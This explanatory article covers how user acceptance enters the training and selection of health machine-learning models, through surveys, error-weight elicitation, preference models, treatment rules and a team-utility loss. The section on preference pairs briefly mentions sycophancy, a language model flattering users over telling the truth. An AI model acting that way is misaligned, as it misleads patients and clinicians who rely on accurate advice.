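# Integrating User Acceptance into the Training of Machine-Learning Models for Health

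## What is user acceptance, and how can it enter training?

User acceptance means that a person acts on, or approves of, the output of a technical system. In health care, the person may be a doctor who receives a warning about a patient, a patient whose phone suggests a walk, or someone reading a chatbot's answer about a drug. Many of these outputs now come from machine-learning models, which are formulas that a computer has fitted to past cases. Developers of these models have mostly aimed for accuracy, but a correct warning helps nobody if hospital staff ignore it. Some researchers have therefore begun to measure acceptance and use the measurements to build models or choose between them.

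In a trial at Vanderbilt University's children's hospital in Nashville, treating teams usually did not follow advice prompted by a model, even though a specialist colleague delivered it. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that used the electronic record to recalculate each child's risk of a blood clot every day. When the risk reached 2.5% for a child in the intervention group, a haematologist (a specialist in blood disorders) read the chart and, where it seemed safe, advised the team in person or by telephone to start a preventive anticoagulant. The teams followed this advice in 74 of the 287 hospital stays in which it was given, or about 26%. Clots occurred in 77 of the 8,717 stays in the intervention group and in 58 of the 8,710 in the control group,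 a difference that chance could explain.

The trial does not show whether more acceptance would have prevented clots, although Walker and colleagues attribute the failure chiefly to low acceptance. Clots developed in 7 of the 74 children (9.5%) whose teams followed the advice and in 9 of the 213 (4.2%) whose teams did not. After adjustment for predicted risk, neither rate differed reliably from that of high-risk children in the control group. The teams chose whom to treat and may have picked the sickest children, and Walker and colleagues also suspect that the standard doses were too low for some. Low acceptance helps to explain why the model changed so little on the wards. The teams also received advice for fewer than a third of the 974 stays that the model flagged, because the haematologists reviewed charts only on weekdays and ruled out many of the children they did review.

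### What "accurate" means here

The Vanderbilt model was accurate by the usual standards. In the control group, it flagged 50 of the 58 stays in which a clot occurred, so its recall (the share of real events that raise an alarm) was 86%. But it flagged 932 stays in all, so its precision (the share of alarms that are real) was about 5%.

Developers often report a third number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The Vanderbilt model reached 0.80. AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not depend on the alarm threshold or on how rare the event is, though both affect the people who answer the alarms.

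*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) shows this gap in a much larger evaluation, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The model, from the records company Epic Systems, predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, its precision was only 0.13 to 0.26, so at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The Cleveland site had the highest AUROC but a precision of 0.20, while an Oregon site with an AUROC of 0.85 had a precision of 0.26. Sepsis was less than a third as common among the Cleveland visits as among the Oregon visits, and when an event is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

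### Four meanings of acceptance

Researchers use "user acceptance" for at least four measurements: what people say they intend to do, how tolerable they find a pattern of errors, what they do when they receive an output, and which of two outputs they prefer. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

**Stated intention to use.** Surveys of intention have a long history outside medicine. In Fred Davis's Technology Acceptance Model of 1989, two beliefs shape a person's attitude to a technology: that it will help them do their work (perceived usefulness) and that it will take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). Attitude influences the intention to use the technology, which in turn influences actual use. Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues later merged this model with seven others into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT. Two of its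 four main predictors, performance expectancy and effort expectancy, correspond closely to Davis's two beliefs. The other two are social influence, which is the user's sense that people who matter to them want them to use the technology, and facilitating conditions, which are the practical support available.

In *Medical Students' Acceptance of Tailored e–Mental Health Apps*, Grüneberg, Bäuerle and colleagues (2025) applied a version of UTAUT to 229 students at a German medical school. They measured acceptance as agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with statements about intending to use such an app, and the average was 3.72. The students' background, symptoms of anxiety and depression, and attitudes to digital life explained 8.2% of the variance in their acceptance scores. Adding performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence raised this to 65.8%. Social influence was the strongest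 predictor.

That is a high figure for a survey, but the predictors and the outcome came from the same questionnaire, which tends to strengthen the correlation between them, and the study did not measure whether any student went on to use an app. The pattern also does not hold everywhere. In *Applying an Extended UTAUT2 Model to Explain User Acceptance*, Schomakers, Lidynia and colleagues (2022) surveyed 707 Germans about lifestyle and therapy apps using a later version of the theory, and report that it explained just 1.9% of the variance in intention. That number may be an error, because it is hard to reconcile with the sizeable individual effects they also report. They found that enjoyment was the only predictor that mattered for both kinds of app, and that expected usefulness was not a significant predictor.

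Surveys of this kind are usually used to explain uptake. A hospital can learn from them that it should win over senior colleagues before launch, or that an app is too fiddly. The answers don't provide a signal for training a model, because they don't refer to particular predictions or kinds of mistake.

**Judged acceptability of errors.** In *How Good is 85%?*, Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015) described an imaginary application to people and gave them 16 scenarios that combined four levels of precision with four of recall. The scenarios expressed these as plain counts. For example, the system noticed 8 of the 10 times you used your clothes dryer, and reported the dryer twice when you were using something else. For each scenario, people rated whether the accuracy was acceptable, whether the system would be useful and whether they would start using it. The first rating measures what Kay and colleagues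 call acceptability of accuracy, which is how tolerable users find a given pattern of errors in a given application. The other two questions come from the Technology Acceptance Model. Because each rating is tied to a known precision and recall, developers can use it in calculations. The weakness is that people are rating errors they have only imagined, and they may find false alarms less tolerable when real ones happen in the middle of the night.

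**Observed behaviour.** Hospital systems and apps record whether people accept a recommendation or override it (reject or change it), and whether they open a prompt or swipe it away. This is the measurement closest to any effect on health, but it is easy to misread. At Vanderbilt, the teams' reasons for declining included an imminent discharge and a central line due to come out within a day. Neither reason means the team thought the model had misjudged the child's risk.

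Users' agreement with a model also needs careful interpretation. In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) studied hospital doctors' responses to 1,830 alerts about inpatients at high risk of death. The doctors disagreed with about 16% of the alerts. Saleska and colleagues then compared two ways of narrowing the alerts, keeping only those the doctors agreed with or raising the model's risk threshold from 25% to 50%. Both were only slightly better than guessing at separating the patients who died within 30 days from the rest, with an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.57. Agreement was, however, associated with many more recorded conversations about the goals of care and more referrals to palliative care. The doctors' responses were therefore a better guide to the care patients received next than to whether the model was right.

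People also sometimes have good reason to ignore an alert. *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert* covers two hospitals where a deterioration score set off 175,357 alerts in a year. At the academic hospital, 2.2% of alerts correctly predicted an intensive-care transfer or death within 12 hours, compared with 7.4% at the community hospital. Nurses generally ignored the alerts. Training that system to be more persuasive without making it more accurate would have made care worse.

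**Preference between outputs.** A person compares two outputs or actions, such as two answers to a patient's question, and picks one. The two options and the choice form a preference pair. Comparing is easier than scoring, and people who disagree about scores can often agree on which of two answers is better. But the chosen answer may still be bad, and a choice made on a screen does not show that anyone would follow the advice. People may also choose the answer that flatters them, which is one cause of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to please the user rather than tell the truth.

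### From choices to numbers: the Bradley–Terry model

To learn from preference pairs, a computer needs to turn choices into values. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two options' values into the probability that a person prefers one of them. If option A has value a and option B has value b, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

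where e is about 2.718. Suppose two replies tell a patient what to do about a missed tablet. Reply A has a value of 1.5 and reply B a value of 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73: out of 100 people, some 73 should prefer A. With equal values the probability is 0.5, and with a difference of 2 it is 0.88.

In practice, the computer works backwards from the observed choices to find the values that make those choices most likely. If 30 of 40 nurses preferred A, the best-fitting difference in value between A and the alternative is the natural logarithm of 30/10, about 1.1.

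The formula uses only the difference between the two values, so adding 10 to both leaves every probability unchanged. Two dangerous replies can therefore produce the same data as two excellent ones, and no number of comparisons will tell the pairs apart unless someone also compares them with a reply of known quality. The formula also ranks all options on a single scale. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it must predict that A beats C even more often, which will be wrong for a group whose members want different things, such as nurses who value brevity and patients who value reassurance.

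### Where acceptance can enter

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For a risk model, a common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. If a child develops a clot and the model had estimated the risk at 10%, the loss for that child is 2.3. If it had estimated 40%, the loss would be 0.9. The computer averages this loss over thousands of past cases and adjusts the model to lower the average. User acceptance can enter at six places around this process.

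The **objective** is what the developers want the finished system to be good at, in terms a user would recognise, such as a particular balance between precision and recall. It often differs from the loss. Precision and recall change in jumps as patients cross the alarm threshold, so they are hard to optimise directly, and developers commonly train on a smoother loss and use the objective to tune the result. Kay and colleagues' ratings can help set the objective because they show how much weight users give to each kind of error.

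Acceptance can also go into the **loss** itself, as a second term:

total loss = prediction error + λ × expected rejection

The number λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the developers will give up for acceptance. In an invented example, one model has a prediction error of 0.30 and users would reject 60% of its advice, while another has an error of 0.33 and a rejection rate of 40%. Each model's total is its error plus λ times its rejection rate, and a lower total is better. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.36 and 0.37, which favors the more accurate model. With λ at 0.2, they are 0.42 and 0.41, which favors the other model. The rejection rate is hard to determine because the developers must predict it for a model that nobody has used yet.

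**Constraints** exclude some models before training begins. Developers might require that a predicted risk never falls when a worrying laboratory value rises, because they expect doctors to distrust a model that breaks this rule even once. If the most accurate model breaks the rule, the constraint reduces accuracy somewhat on the training cases, but a medically true rule may also keep the model from learning chance patterns in its data.

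The **training data** determine what the model treats as a correct answer. Developers can add clinicians' decisions to the record of what happened to patients, or collect preference pairs. Changes to the data can also do harm. If a developer relabelled the child in each Vanderbilt refusal as being at no risk, the model would learn that children about to go home do not get clots.

Some systems learn by acting, like an app that decides each afternoon whether to suggest a walk. They learn to increase a score called a **reward**. The app might get one point when the user opens the suggestion, or one for every hundred steps the user takes in the next half hour, and it would learn to behave differently under each reward. Unlike a label in a hospital record, a reward arrives only after the system acts and only for the action it took, so when the app suggests a walk, it gets no data on what would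 have happened that day without the suggestion. Language models can also learn this way, with values from a Bradley–Terry model as the reward.

Finally, developers can leave training alone and use acceptance to **choose among finished models**. They build several for accuracy, let users work with them or rate their errors, and keep the one that does best with users. Choosing the alarm threshold also belongs here. This approach takes the least effort of the six, but it can only pick from the models that ordinary training produced.

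### Changes that leave the model as it was

Much of what hospitals do to win acceptance happens outside these six places. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* distinguishes five ways of delivering a prediction: a pop-up that interrupts, a display that staff must choose to view, a ranked list of patients, a link to a ready-made set of orders, and a message to a particular team. Switching between them doesn't change the risk scores. Neither does silencing repeat alarms for eight hours after the first, which Wong and colleagues simulated for the Epic model.

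Consultation with users is harder to classify, because it can change both the model and the workflow around it. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke University's hospital built Sepsis Watch, a sepsis warning system. An earlier pop-up alert there had fired more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of the notifications. For the new system, the team changed the workflow by having a nurse screen the warnings and telephone the doctor. But clinicians also affected which patients the model flagged, because they specified the data it would use and helped set its high-risk threshold by repeatedly reviewing patients' charts. At that threshold, precision was 20%, no better than at several of the sites in Wong and colleagues' evaluation.

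Whether user feedback changes a model or only its interface can depend on the format of the data. Brown's *For successful machine learning tools, talk with end users* describes a tool at a hospital network in New York state that predicted which patients would soon be readmitted. Care managers noticed that it missed patients they would have called high-risk, because it lacked facts such as whether a patient lived alone or had no car. Those facts were in free-text notes that the developers could not feed into the model, so they built a dashboard that showed the additional information next to the score. The dashboard was more useful to the care managers, but the score still did not account for those facts. If the developers had been able to turn the notes into an input and refit the model, the same complaint would have changed the prediction.

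## How can people's stated preferences set a model's objective?

A developer who sets an alarm threshold has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed event. Users have views on this, but few can state them as a number. Researchers therefore ask easier questions, such as whether a described system would be acceptable or which of two systems is better, and use the answers to calculate how much weight users give each kind of error. They use similar methods to balance a treatment's benefits against its side effects.

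### From ratings to a weight

Kay and colleagues fitted a formula to the acceptability ratings from their 16 imaginary scenarios to find out how people weigh precision against recall. Precision and recall each took the values 0.5, 0.66, 0.833 and 1. Ratings ran from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely" on a seven-point scale, and Kay and colleagues counted "slightly likely" or higher as acceptance.

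They then combined precision (P) and recall (R) into one score, a weighted power mean:

M = [αP^p + (1 − α)R^p]^(1/p)

The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the weight on precision. At 0.5 the two count equally, and below 0.5 recall counts for more. The number p sets the type of average. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and with p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which at α = 0.5 is the F1 score that developers often report. As p approaches 0, it becomes the weighted geometric mean:

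M = P^α R^(1−α)

A lower p penalises a gap between precision and recall more heavily. With equal weights, a system with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.75 on the ordinary average (p = 1), 0.71 on the geometric mean (p = 0) and 0.67 on the harmonic mean (p = −1).

In the last step, Kay and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a yes-or-no result. They used a scenario's score M to predict whether a person would accept the scenario, allowing for how lenient that person was in general. They looked for the α and p that best fitted the answers, with a separate α for each application. The geometric mean was the most credible average, with a probability of 0.81, against 0.17 for the harmonic mean. A rise of 0.01 in the score typically raised the odds of acceptance by about 20%.

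The first study had 50 participants in two groups. One group, of 24 people, rated a home alarm that detects strangers. α was 0.42 when the alarm sent the owner a text message and 0.53 when it called the police. The difference makes sense because a false alarm is more serious when the police are called. The right weight therefore depends on what happens after a detection, so a developer can't choose it by studying the classifier alone.

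The comparison between the text and police versions is more reliable than any single α value, because the same people rated both. The other 26 people also rated the text-message alarm, alongside an electricity monitor and a tool for locating colleagues, and their α for the alarm was 0.30. The two groups' estimates for this alarm therefore differ by about as much as the first group's estimates for the text and police versions. Kay and colleagues judged the two groups' estimates compatible and got 0.36 when they pooled the data.

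A second study tested whether answers about imaginary systems predict opinions of real ones. Twenty-two people rated weather services they already used, and Kay and colleagues knew how often each service had correctly predicted rain in Seattle. The model predicted these ratings with a mean error of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. Always guessing the median rating would have given an error of 1.09, so the survey helped only a little. People were also less sensitive to accuracy in the real services than in hypothetical ones, and found the real ones more acceptable at the same accuracy. A survey may therefore exaggerate how much users will care about a small improvement in accuracy.

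None of the tested applications was medical. Kay and colleagues left health out because many health systems serve particular groups, such as people with one condition or those caring for an older relative, and those are the people a survey should ask. They suspected that health applications would need higher accuracy. They also found that 20 to 25 people per application were enough to estimate the weights, so even a small clinic could run such a survey.

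### The weight applied to a fall detector

Suppose a developer has built a wearable fall detector and can choose between two thresholds. Setting X has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.95. For every 100 falls, it catches 95 and raises about 63 false alarms. Setting Y has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.70, so it catches 70 falls and raises about 12 false alarms. The geometric formula gives these scores:

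| Weight on precision (α) | Setting X | Setting Y | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.74 | X |
| 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.76 | X |
| 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.78 | Y |
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.80 | Y |

The choice reverses at an α of about 0.47. If wearers weighed errors as Kay and colleagues' participants did, the developer would choose X for a detector that texts a daughter and Y for one that calls an emergency service. X and Y score almost the same when α is near 0.47, and a survey of 20 people could easily put α on the wrong side of that value. The wrong choice would then make little difference on average, though individual users may still care a great deal.

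Precision and recall also count all mistakes of one kind equally, although users mind some more than others. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern et al., 2023), 225 people each judged one of five invented classifiers that sorted sentences by topic. Three of the classifiers had the same accuracy, 73%, but one made its mistakes on sentences that people find easy to sort, one on difficult sentences and one on impossible ones. People perceived the lowest accuracy when the mistakes were on easy sentences. Wearers of a fall detector might likewise forgive a false alarm when they drop heavily into a chair, but not one while they are asleep.

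### What people want from seizure alarms

Research on epilepsy devices comes closer to a medical version of this survey. *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy* reviews several studies of acceptable detection and false-alarm rates. At minimum, patients wanted a device to detect or predict more than 90% of seizures. Designers can use that figure as a target, but it doesn't show how many extra false alarms people would accept to raise detection from 90% to 95%. Kay and colleagues' scenarios can measure that trade-off because each one specifies both rates.

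Some devices reach the target under supervision. In *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, a heart monitor detected 90.5% of 42 seizures (confidence interval 77.4% to 97.3%). All 42 occurred in 17 of the 36 patients who had seizures during the study. The device was suitable for these 17 because their seizures changed their heart activity enough.

*Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* covers 152 patients in hospital monitoring units. The device detected 96% of convulsive seizures and raised 0.83 false alarms a day. The study uses a daily rate because it estimates the burden on families regardless of how often a patient has seizures. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on seizure frequency. With these figures, it would be about half for a patient who had one seizure a day and about 4% for a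 patient who had one a month. A survey for such a device should probably describe false alarms per week rather than precision.

The time of day may matter too. *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring* analysed 2,876 alarms from a night-time device worn by 65 children. Thirty percent of the false alarms came between 6 and 9 in the morning, when children were waking and moving about. The study supports exploring alarm thresholds that vary with the time or the child's state. A parent may well mind a false alarm at 3 a.m. more than one at 8 a.m., so a developer could ask parents about night and morning alarms separately.

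Tolerance for false alarms also depends on what the device is for. *Seizure Diaries and Forecasting With Wearables* notes that false alarms can make people stop using a seizure detector, but argues that they matter less in forecasting, because nobody expects every high-risk period to end in a seizure. Still, a loose forecast would not satisfy every patient. In *A Patient Perspective on Seizure Detection and Forecasting*, Evan Moss, whose seizures come in two-week cycles, explains that he can already tell when one is getting close and wants to know which day it will happen.

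Designers make these trade-offs even without a survey. The wearable in *An ESP32-S3 Multimodal Wearable Sensor Platform with Embedded XGBoost* sounds an alarm only when the estimated probability of a seizure is at least 0.85 and three windows of data confirm it. It raised 0.31 false alarms per 24 hours. According to the study, such settings reduce false alarms but make detection slower and less sensitive to short or unusual seizures. Any such setting implies a value of α, even if no one has calculated it.

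### Metric elicitation: from choices to a threshold

A developer can ask a person to choose between two classifiers instead of asking for ratings. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) developed this approach in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*. Their example is a doctor who uses a model to diagnose cancer and has an unstated view of how bad each kind of error is. Metric elicitation is designed to infer that view from as few comparisons as possible. Each comparison shows two confusion matrices, tables of how many people a classifier correctly flags, wrongly flags, misses and correctly clears.

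In the simplest version, the doctor's score for a classifier is

score = a × TN + (1 − a) × TP

where TP is the share of all patients who have cancer and whom the classifier flags, TN is the share who are healthy and whom it clears, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. This weight leads directly to an alarm threshold. If a patient has a probability q of cancer, flagging the patient earns (1 − a) × q on average, and clearing the patient earns a × (1 − q). Flagging is the better choice when q is at least a. A doctor with a weight of 0.125 should therefore want the model to flag everyone whose risk is 12.5% or more. For this doctor, a missed cancer is seven times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.875 / 0.125 = 7.

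Because each weight corresponds to one threshold, the computer can search for the weight by repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds. In each round, the doctor compares neighbouring thresholds from a set of five, which takes four questions. The first set is evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The answers show which half of the range contains the preferred threshold, and the next round searches that half. Five rounds, or up to 20 questions, narrow the range to about 0.03. The search depends on the model's risk estimates being right. If a model estimates a 12.5% risk for patients whose true risk is 5%, the doctor's threshold will flag too many people.

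Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) first tried the method on real people in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. Ten people in their twenties, who reported at most some knowledge of health care, compared classifiers for breast cancer. All ten thought that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. The method used their comparisons to estimate how much weight each person put on healthy patients, and the weights ranged from 0.031 to 0.359. The person with the highest weight treated a missed cancer as about twice as bad as a false alarm, while the two people with the lowest weight treated it as about 31 times as bad.

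Ali and colleagues then showed each person 15 more pairs and checked whether the recovered score predicted their choices. It did at least 87% of the time for nine of the ten people, and 73% of the time for the other. These results are encouraging, but the study did not compare the score with a simpler method. A rule that always picked the classifier with fewer missed cancers might have predicted many of the same choices.

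The method described so far covers only the errors in the confusion matrix. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) extends it to other costs and rewards, such as delay and expense, which may also affect which classifier is best in practice.

### Patients' preferences in treatment rules

For a treatment, the mix of good and bad effects matters more than the errors. An individualized treatment rule is a formula that uses a patient's information to recommend a treatment. Statisticians usually build one to maximise a single outcome, such as symptom relief. *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (Butler, Laber and colleagues, 2018) presents a rule that balances two outcomes according to each patient's preferences.

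Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) explain the method in *Precision Medicine*, a lecture series. Patients can't simply choose the weights themselves, because that would take special training. They answer a yes-or-no questionnaire instead, and the method turns the answers into a recommendation in three steps:

1. Regressions on data from past patients predict how well this patient would do on each treatment, both for symptoms (Y) and for freedom from side effects (Z).
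2. A second model estimates a hidden preference, h, from the questionnaire. It assumes that the probability of a "yes" to each question changes smoothly with h.
3. A formula turns h into a weight and combines the two predictions: utility = Φ(h) × Y + (1 − Φ(h)) × Z. The rule recommends the treatment with the highest predicted utility.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A patient with h = 0 gives both outcomes a weight of 0.5. With h = 1, the weight on symptoms is 0.84, so symptoms matter roughly five times as much to the patient as side effects.

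In an invented example, drug A scores 0.7 for symptoms and 0.4 for freedom from side effects, and drug B scores 0.5 and 0.7. For a patient who gives symptoms a weight of 0.7, the utilities are 0.61 for A and 0.56 for B, so the rule recommends A. For a patient who gives symptoms a weight of 0.4, the utilities are 0.52 and 0.62, so the rule recommends B. The recommendation changes at a symptom weight of 0.6.

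Butler and colleagues applied the method to CATIE, a large American trial of drugs for schizophrenia. They compared four newer antipsychotics, as a group, with an older one, perphenazine. They used nine questions about attitudes to medication to measure patients' preferences. A rule based on symptoms alone tended to favour the newer drugs, and a rule based on side effects tended to favour perphenazine. The rule that used patients' preferences fell between the two. This new analysis of a finished trial shows that preferences change the recommendations, but it did not test whether patients would be more willing to take the recommended drug.

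Butler and colleagues proved that, with the right weight, the two-outcome formula leads to the same recommendations as the actual preferences of any patient who always prefers a treatment that is better on both outcomes. Finding that weight is harder. Researchers can use answers about attitudes to medication to rank patients from keen to reluctant, but they can't tell from those answers how much symptom relief a patient would give up to avoid one side effect, so the formula relies on an assumed amount.

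Researchers can also ask people about trade-offs more directly. *Involving Patients in Weighting Benefits and Harms of Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* used best-worst scaling, in which patients see a description of a possible treatment and pick its best and worst features. Interviews with 18 patients determined which features to include, so the descriptions covered what patients cared about.

*Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (Luckett, Laber and Kosorok, 2017) infers the weights from clinicians' past decisions instead of asking questions. The method assumes that clinicians try to do what is best for each patient by that patient's own standards, and often but not always succeed. It works out the best treatment for every patient under each candidate weight, then keeps the weight that makes the clinicians' choices most likely.

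In simulations, the method worked well when there were many patients or the clinicians were usually right. With 100 patients and clinicians who chose correctly 60% of the time, the estimated weight averaged 0.29 when the true value was 0.25, but its standard deviation was 0.22. With 500 patients, the standard deviation fell to 0.08. Estimating a weight that varied between patients required more data. With 100 patients, the resulting rule scored 1.53 on average, worse than the 1.59 from a rule that ignored one of the outcomes. With 500 patients, it scored 1.68, close to the best possible score of 1.74.

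The method's weak point is its assumption about clinicians, because it allows for mistakes but can't separate a bias they share from a patient's preference. If psychiatrists as a group paid too little attention to weight gain, the estimated weights would be the same as if their patients didn't mind it. Luckett and colleagues also applied the method to records from a study of people with bipolar disorder, for whom antidepressants may relieve depression but set off mania. Doctors and patients may well disagree about that risk.

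Later work covers illnesses that need a series of decisions. *A Flexible Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Into Q-Learning* (Zitovsky, Wilson and Kosorok, 2023) adds preferences to a method that estimates the long-run value of each treatment at each stage. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (Zhong and Wang, 2026) allows for more than two treatments and uses a new questionnaire at every stage, because preferences change. Zhong and Wang describe a student with epilepsy who would give up driving to keep a clear head while living in a city, but reverses that decision after moving to the suburbs. Their algorithm finds the best rule for the last stage first and works backwards. They have tested it only on simulated patients.

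Preferences can change a recommendation only if the treatments differ in their effects. *Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* (2022) built treatment rules for a cancer trial under three sets of preference weights. The optimal rule did not perform statistically significantly better than giving everyone chemotherapy plus the drug panitumumab. The study suggests that the two treatments may have had similar effects in patients for whom the rules recommended different treatments.

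### Whose preferences should count?

Developers often find it easier to survey the public than to survey patients. *Impact of schizophrenia and schizophrenia treatment-related adverse events on quality of life* found that patients and laypeople gave clearly different values to states of health, although they ranked them in a similar order, with relapse and drug-induced movement problems among the worst. A similar ranking is not enough for a treatment rule, because the choice of treatment can also depend on the exact weights. In the example of drugs A and B, giving symptoms a weight of 0.55 or 0.65 puts them first either way, but the two weights lead to different drugs. When a treatment affects only the patient, the weights should come from that patient where possible.

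Alarms are harder because missed falls and false alarms affect different people. A missed fall leaves the wearer of a fall detector on the floor, while a false alarm may make a daughter leave work to check. Suppose the wearer's α is 0.3 and the daughter's is 0.7. Their average, 0.5, selects setting Y, which misses 30 of every 100 falls, the outcome the wearer most wanted to avoid. It would be better to use setting X but have the detector first prompt the wearer to confirm that they are all right, and call the daughter only if there is no reply. That would spare the daughter many false alarms without missing more falls.

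Clinicians may also disagree with patients, and most of the methods above use only one party's preferences. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study, criticises Butler and colleagues' approach and its successors for not modelling conflicts between patients and providers. Clinicians usually know more than patients about how likely an outcome is, which is a good reason to rely on them for the predictions Y and Z, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much a patient should mind a side effect.

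*Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) considers when a rule may give patients something other than the treatment they asked for. It suggests that this may be permissible in medicine, since a physician often knows more than the patient and may be able to persuade them. The study also notes that people who know how the rule works may misstate their preferences to get the treatment they want. It derives a rule for choosing between two treatments that gives people no strong incentive to do so, but using the rule requires knowing how true preferences are distributed in the population.

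Some decisions can't follow each person's own weights, because a heart given to one patient is not available to another. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked 26 people to compare possible results of the American heart-transplant system (*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, 2026). Each result combined six measures, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. An algorithm estimated each person's weights from about 40 comparisons, and these weights predicted about 76% of further choices. The researchers then averaged the weights across people and trained an allocation policy to maximise the score calculated with those averages.

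In a simulation based on records from 2019, their policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current policy. A much simpler rule, which gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years of life to gain, achieved 92%. Most of the gain therefore came from pursuing the aim that people weighted most heavily. Using the full set of weights still raised the share of patients from disadvantaged communities who received a transplant, from 60.8% under the simpler rule to 66.2%.

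Participants disagreed a good deal, which the average weights don't show. Transplant rates for patients who are biologically hard to match had a mean weight of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16, which suggests that a few people cared about them a lot and many hardly cared at all. The 26 participants also came from academic communities, and people waiting for a heart might choose differently.

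## How can a model be trained on the chance that its advice is accepted?

Surveys and comparisons show which errors people mind most, but not how likely a particular doctor is to act on a particular recommendation. A developer who can estimate that chance can include it in the training loss, so that a mistake counts more when the doctor is more likely to follow the advice. The aim is to improve team performance, which is the quality of the final decisions when a person may accept or reject a model's advice.

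### Scoring the team instead of the model

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, started from a simple picture of how people use a model. The model gives a label, such as "will survive", and a confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that label. The user either accepts the label or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct final decision earns one point, a wrong one loses β points, and solving the case costs λ points in time and effort. (λ is a cost here, not the trade-off weight it stood for earlier.)

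| | Final decision correct | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 1 | −β |
| User solves | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Suppose the user gets a share a of solved cases right, and the confidence c is the true chance that the label is correct. Accepting then earns c − (1 − c)β on average, which is the same as (1 + β)c − β. Solving earns (1 + β)a − β − λ. A user who wants the most points accepts when the first amount is at least as large as the second. The −β appears in both and cancels, and dividing by 1 + β gives the rule:

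accept when c ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

Users who are more skilled, or who face worse consequences from errors, therefore need the model to be more confident before they accept its advice. Users who are short of time accept advice at lower confidence.

In their main experiments, Bansal and colleagues set a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so the threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. This user never makes a mistake but loses half a point for each case they solve, so solving always earns 0.5. Accepting earns 2c − 1, which is also 0.5 when c is 0.75.

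The training loss is the team's expected score with the sign reversed. For a past patient, the true outcome is known, so the score can be calculated from q, the probability the model gave to that outcome. The expected score is 2q − 1 if the model's confidence reached 0.75, and 0.5 if it did not. If a patient died and the model had put 60% on survival, its label was wrong, but its confidence was below 0.75, so the doctor would have solved the case and the team would have scored 0.5. The team would also have scored 0.5 if the model had put 60% on death. That correction lowers the usual logarithmic loss from 0.92 to 0.51, so ordinary training pushes the model towards it, but the team loss stays the same. Above the threshold, an error lowers the score sharply, from 0.8 if the model puts 90% on death for this patient to −0.8 if it puts 90% on survival.

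The difference matters when a model is too simple to get every case right, because training must then leave errors somewhere. The team loss lets them fall below the threshold, where the user will catch them. On synthetic data that Bansal and colleagues built to show this effect, training with the team loss lowered a linear model's accuracy by 0.165 but raised the score the team earned from 0.593 to 0.654.

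The loss is also hard to minimise. Training works by making small changes to the model that lower the loss, but when the model's confidence in a case is below the threshold, no small change lowers the loss for that case. New models are uncertain about almost every case, so training stalled immediately. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by starting from the most accurate model and adjusting it.

### Results on hospital deaths and credit

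One test used 21,139 hospital records from the MIMIC database to predict which patients would die in hospital. Another used credit records from the scoring company FICO. The table shows the results for linear models. Expected utility is the score calculated from the model's own probabilities, and realised utility is the score from counting right and wrong decisions.

| Data and training loss | Accuracy | Expected utility | Realised utility |
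|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths, ordinary loss | 0.881 | 0.694 | 0.800 |
| Hospital deaths, team loss | 0.877 | 0.760 | 0.765 |
| Credit, ordinary loss | 0.729 | 0.487 | 0.575 |
| Credit, team loss | 0.482 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

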